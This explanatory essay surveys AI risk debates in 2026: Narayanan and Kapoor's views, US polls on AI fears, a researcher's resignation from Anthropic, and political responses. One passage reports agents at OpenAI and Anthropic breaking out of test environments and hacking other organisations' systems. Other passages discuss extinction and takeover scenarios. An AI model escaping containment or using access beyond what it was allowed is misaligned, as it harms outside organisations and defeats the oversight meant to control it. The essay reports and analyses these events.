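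Many AI executives answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics. Other people do the reverse, treating existing professions and institutions as fixed and wanting AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years whoever discovers the drug. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the trials but should also ask how to make them faster without making them less safe.

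Narayanan and Kapoor had already said much of this in "AI as Normal Technology", published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that AI's effects on society depend on how people deploy it, and they favoured resilience, meaning the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harms they can't foresee. In 2026 they still consider resilience the most neglected defence and alignment only one of several.

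Their treatment of self-improving AI has changed more. In their 2025 guide, they treated it as hypothetical and said their argument could still hold if it happened, since many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. By November 2026 they were founding an organisation, STABL, partly to measure how close it was and to get early warning of its effects. They still doubt that it is near. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended ones, and when they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. In 2025 they argued mainly against people who expected superintelligence, but now they also argue against defenders of the status quo.

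The two had moved less than halfway towards the views of people who fear extinction. They had accepted that capabilities would keep rising quickly, which their theory had always allowed, but they still thought, for the same reasons as before, that society would have time to respond.

Events in 2026 challenged one of those reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", which leaves people many chances to step in before anything goes wrong. But agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting an agent to a network is already a kind of deployment, and that better containment is the sort of outside limit they have in mind. Some of the chances to step in would still come earlier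 than they suggested, inside the companies, where outsiders have the least say.

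## How public and political opinion changed

Most Americans were uneasy about AI before the most widely read warnings of 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data and found that people with a negative view of AI outnumbered those with a positive one in all five. Roser left out polls of volunteers, who can differ greatly from the general public. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel.

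### What the pollsters asked

Pew asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021 the mainly concerned outnumbered the mainly excited by about two to one. By June 2025 the ratio was five to one (50% to 10%), and a year later the figures were 52% and 9% (Pew Research Center, 2026). Most of the change came before 2025, and the change in the final year is small enough to be chance. Wording may explain a little of the earlier change, because in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples.

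Young adults' opinions of AI have worsened more recently. According to Gallup (2026), the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023 and 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In February, 63% said it was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). At the end of September, the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 8% "too slow" and about a quarter "about right".

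Answers to questions about human survival vary much more. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Three other polls included similar questions. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a YouGov poll for Yahoo News, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll commissioned by the magazine The Argument. In the third, YouGov asked about technology in general without naming AI.

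| When | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| March 2026 | Adults | How concerned they are that a technology will end the human race | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
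| September 2026 | Adults | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

The figures in the last column don't form a trend, because the questions differ too much. Read as a trend, they would suggest that fear fell by half and then nearly tripled within a year, which is hard to believe. Somebody who gives AI a 2% chance of killing everyone could be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. The September wording is also easy to agree with, since the systems only "could potentially" threaten anyone. That explains some of the gap between 73% and 27%, but not the one between 53% and 27%, because both of those polls asked about likelihood. Perhaps some people count the collapse of civilisation as the destruction of humanity but not as extinction.

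YouGov asked Americans in 2023 and again in September 2026 whether they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

People fear other harms from AI more than extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. In the university's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his own job. He said he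 could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night.

### Whether frightened people trust the industry

None of these questions is about whether companies or experts exaggerate the danger. A respondent who thinks AI executives talk up the risk to impress investors, but that AI may still be dangerous, can only answer that she is concerned. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, nevertheless treats a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans are "buying" what AI leaders say about their technology.

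People's other answers make that doubtful. Gallup found that most Americans have little or no trust in how businesses use AI, and that this trust had declined. OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, only 5% thought the people and organisations leading AI's development represented their interests. If that share was the same in September, at least 68% of Americans were worried about human survival but didn't think those leaders represented their interests, even assuming that everyone in the 5% was worried.

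Trust in the companies therefore can't explain why most frightened people are frightened. Some may be frightened because they distrust the companies, since a firm that says its product could kill everyone and keeps building it sounds worse to someone who already considers the firm reckless. But people who distrust an industry can still absorb its picture of the future from the news, and these polls can't show how many have.

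Most people want more oversight of AI, which is consistent with this distrust. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. People don't have much faith in politicians either. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% said the Democrats, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

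### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he heard the same people express fear. His claim implied that the companies were playing down the danger in public, the reverse of the usual accusation.

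Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, soon replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

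Coxon told Axios the next day that he had left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

Television programmes covered the story immediately. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Coxon told the American interviewer Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Derbyshire could have asked Hinton what the estimate was based on, and viewers might have learned more from his answer than from the number.

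Coxon's post reached more than 100 million accounts within days. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that better-known people had already said much the same. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, his post warning that "the world is in peril" got about a million in two days.

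Lichtenberg thinks the difference was mostly timing. In February and March, just as Sharma was leaving, people turned against the data centres that run AI. By September, 77% of respondents to one survey were worried about higher electricity prices, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed data centres, had moved to pause or restrict them. People who were already angry with AI companies were receptive to worse claims about them.

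He also suggests an explanation that has little to do with AI, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". A claim seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated, whatever the evidence. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's very large audience is no reason to believe him either more or less than Sharma.

The episode had little visible effect on polls about the pace of AI. About two and a half weeks after the resignation, AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was moving too fast, almost the same as Pew's 63% in February. The questions were not identical, so the comparison could hide a small rise. But most of those alarmed by Coxon probably already thought AI was moving too fast.

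### The attacks on Coxon and the replies

*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) describes a campaign of character assassination against Coxon, apparently from the political right. Marcus had seen lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, which he thought might come from an inaccurate profile written by AI. He had also seen a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. Another claim was that Coxon was an entry-level employee, which Marcus called absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

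Critics of the industry, too, doubted Coxon's experience. Two days later, Tenbarge (2026) wrote in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Even if that is right, it is a poor reason to ignore his account of what colleagues at two companies said to each other, because he had been at the other company for much longer.

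Marcus defended Coxon's honesty but not his forecast. He valued the thread as testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, and he agreed that the companies were guilty of hubris. But he thought that knowing how to build AI gave them no special insight into war, politics or how the rest of the world works. He accepted that machines would presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he had never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligent machine would get from wanting power to killing every human being. He made the same complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

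An AI could do terrible damage, or take power permanently, without killing everyone, and headlines about extinction leave out that difference. This is a fair criticism of the claim about danger, rather than of the person making it. But showing that extinction is unlikely would not rule out the other outcomes.

Marcus also argues that a decade of such talk has made the AI companies richer and more powerful. Each time doomers "scream that AI is going to kill us all", he writes, investors put in billions more. He offers little evidence that the warnings caused the investment. His argument is notable mainly because he wants people to take the risks of AI seriously and thinks Coxon is sincere, but still believes that warnings like Coxon's feed the hype.

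Philip Ball replied in October that reporters covering Coxon and Hubinger had done remarkably little to question where their claims came from, because reporters assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He argues that Silicon Valley has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that the supposed danger of AI flatters them. He sees this framing as the main problem, so he thinks arguing about whether the probability is 10% or 1% misses the point.

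Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an authority on the future. But the probability matters a great deal to anyone who might die, and changing the framing won't change it. The complaint about expertise has also reversed since 2014, when AI researchers dismissed Bostrom, Hawking and Musk for not building AI. In 2026 critics dismissed Coxon and Hubinger for building it. Accepting both objections would leave almost nobody to listen to except academics like Yoshua Bengio, whose warnings have been much the same.

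As alarm about AI spread, so did replies to it. After discussing the dangers of AI, the American political site Talking Points Memo sent its readers to Gary Marcus, and its *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* calls him "highly respected". Lehmann (2026) interviewed Jerry Kaplan for Quillette, in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, about what incidents with rogue agents had and had not shown. Many people who had never thought about extinction by AI must have encountered the warning and the claim that it was hype in the same week.

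### How politicians responded

Within about two days of Coxon's post, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, including compulsory safeguards and testing.

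On 14 September, six days after the resignation, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That is a stronger charge than hype, because it implies that somebody is lying. He also opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

His tone then softened. In early October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by his director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but in the same remarks he said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

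Trump had moved some way from "hoax", since accepting guardrails meant admitting that there was something to guard against. However, he may have been thinking more of cyberattacks than of extinction, and he had changed his description of the problem more than his view of regulation. In September, 67% of voters disapproved of how he was handling AI.

Sanders went furthest in the other direction. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalize today's AI. In November, it reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. In early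 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for a pause and a ban.

Sanders, who had attacked large corporations for decades, responded to warnings from inside the AI companies by trying to ban what they were building. But according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans seem to want to slow AI's development rather than stop it.

### Parties and priorities

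Concern about AI used to be similar in both parties, and by some measures it still is. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Around the same time, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%, a much wider gap. The two organisations poll differently, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with YouGov's finding that only liberals had become more afraid for humanity since 2023. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a wide gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

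Fear of extinction from AI has grown among liberals, although several of the best-known writers who call that risk corporate hype, such as Richard Seymour in Jacobin, are on the left. This is surprising if criticism of the industry makes people dismiss its warnings. Dislike of the companies may lead some people to conclude that rich men are lying about the danger to get richer, and others to conclude that those men are building something dangerous. Liberals may also have reacted against a president who was friendly to the industry. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

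By the middle of 2026, fear of AI had not yet become a reason to vote for anyone. In the poll that Jain discusses, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Jain's title says they "don't care". They might care but think that no politician can do anything about it, or they might have said "likely" to a pollster without thinking it through. A senator can learn from such a poll that warning about AI is safe, but not that it will win an election.

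### Hostility from the left and the right

People who warn about AI have opponents in both political camps, who disagree about whose interests the warnings serve. On the right, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to obtain favourable rules, and the thread about Coxon portrayed him as a tool of the Democrats. Tenbarge promised in a newsletter to expose a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Within one week, Coxon had been accused of partisan opposition to the industry's allies and of helping the industry's owners, two charges that are hard to reconcile.

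Violence can also discredit a cause. In 2015 Bengio feared that someone who believed in the danger might attack AI researchers, and in 2026 somebody attacked Sam Altman's home. Critics who wanted to blame risk advocates for that attack would first have to show that the attacker was acting on the advocates' warnings. That would be a reason to warn people more carefully, but it wouldn't show that the warnings were exaggerated.
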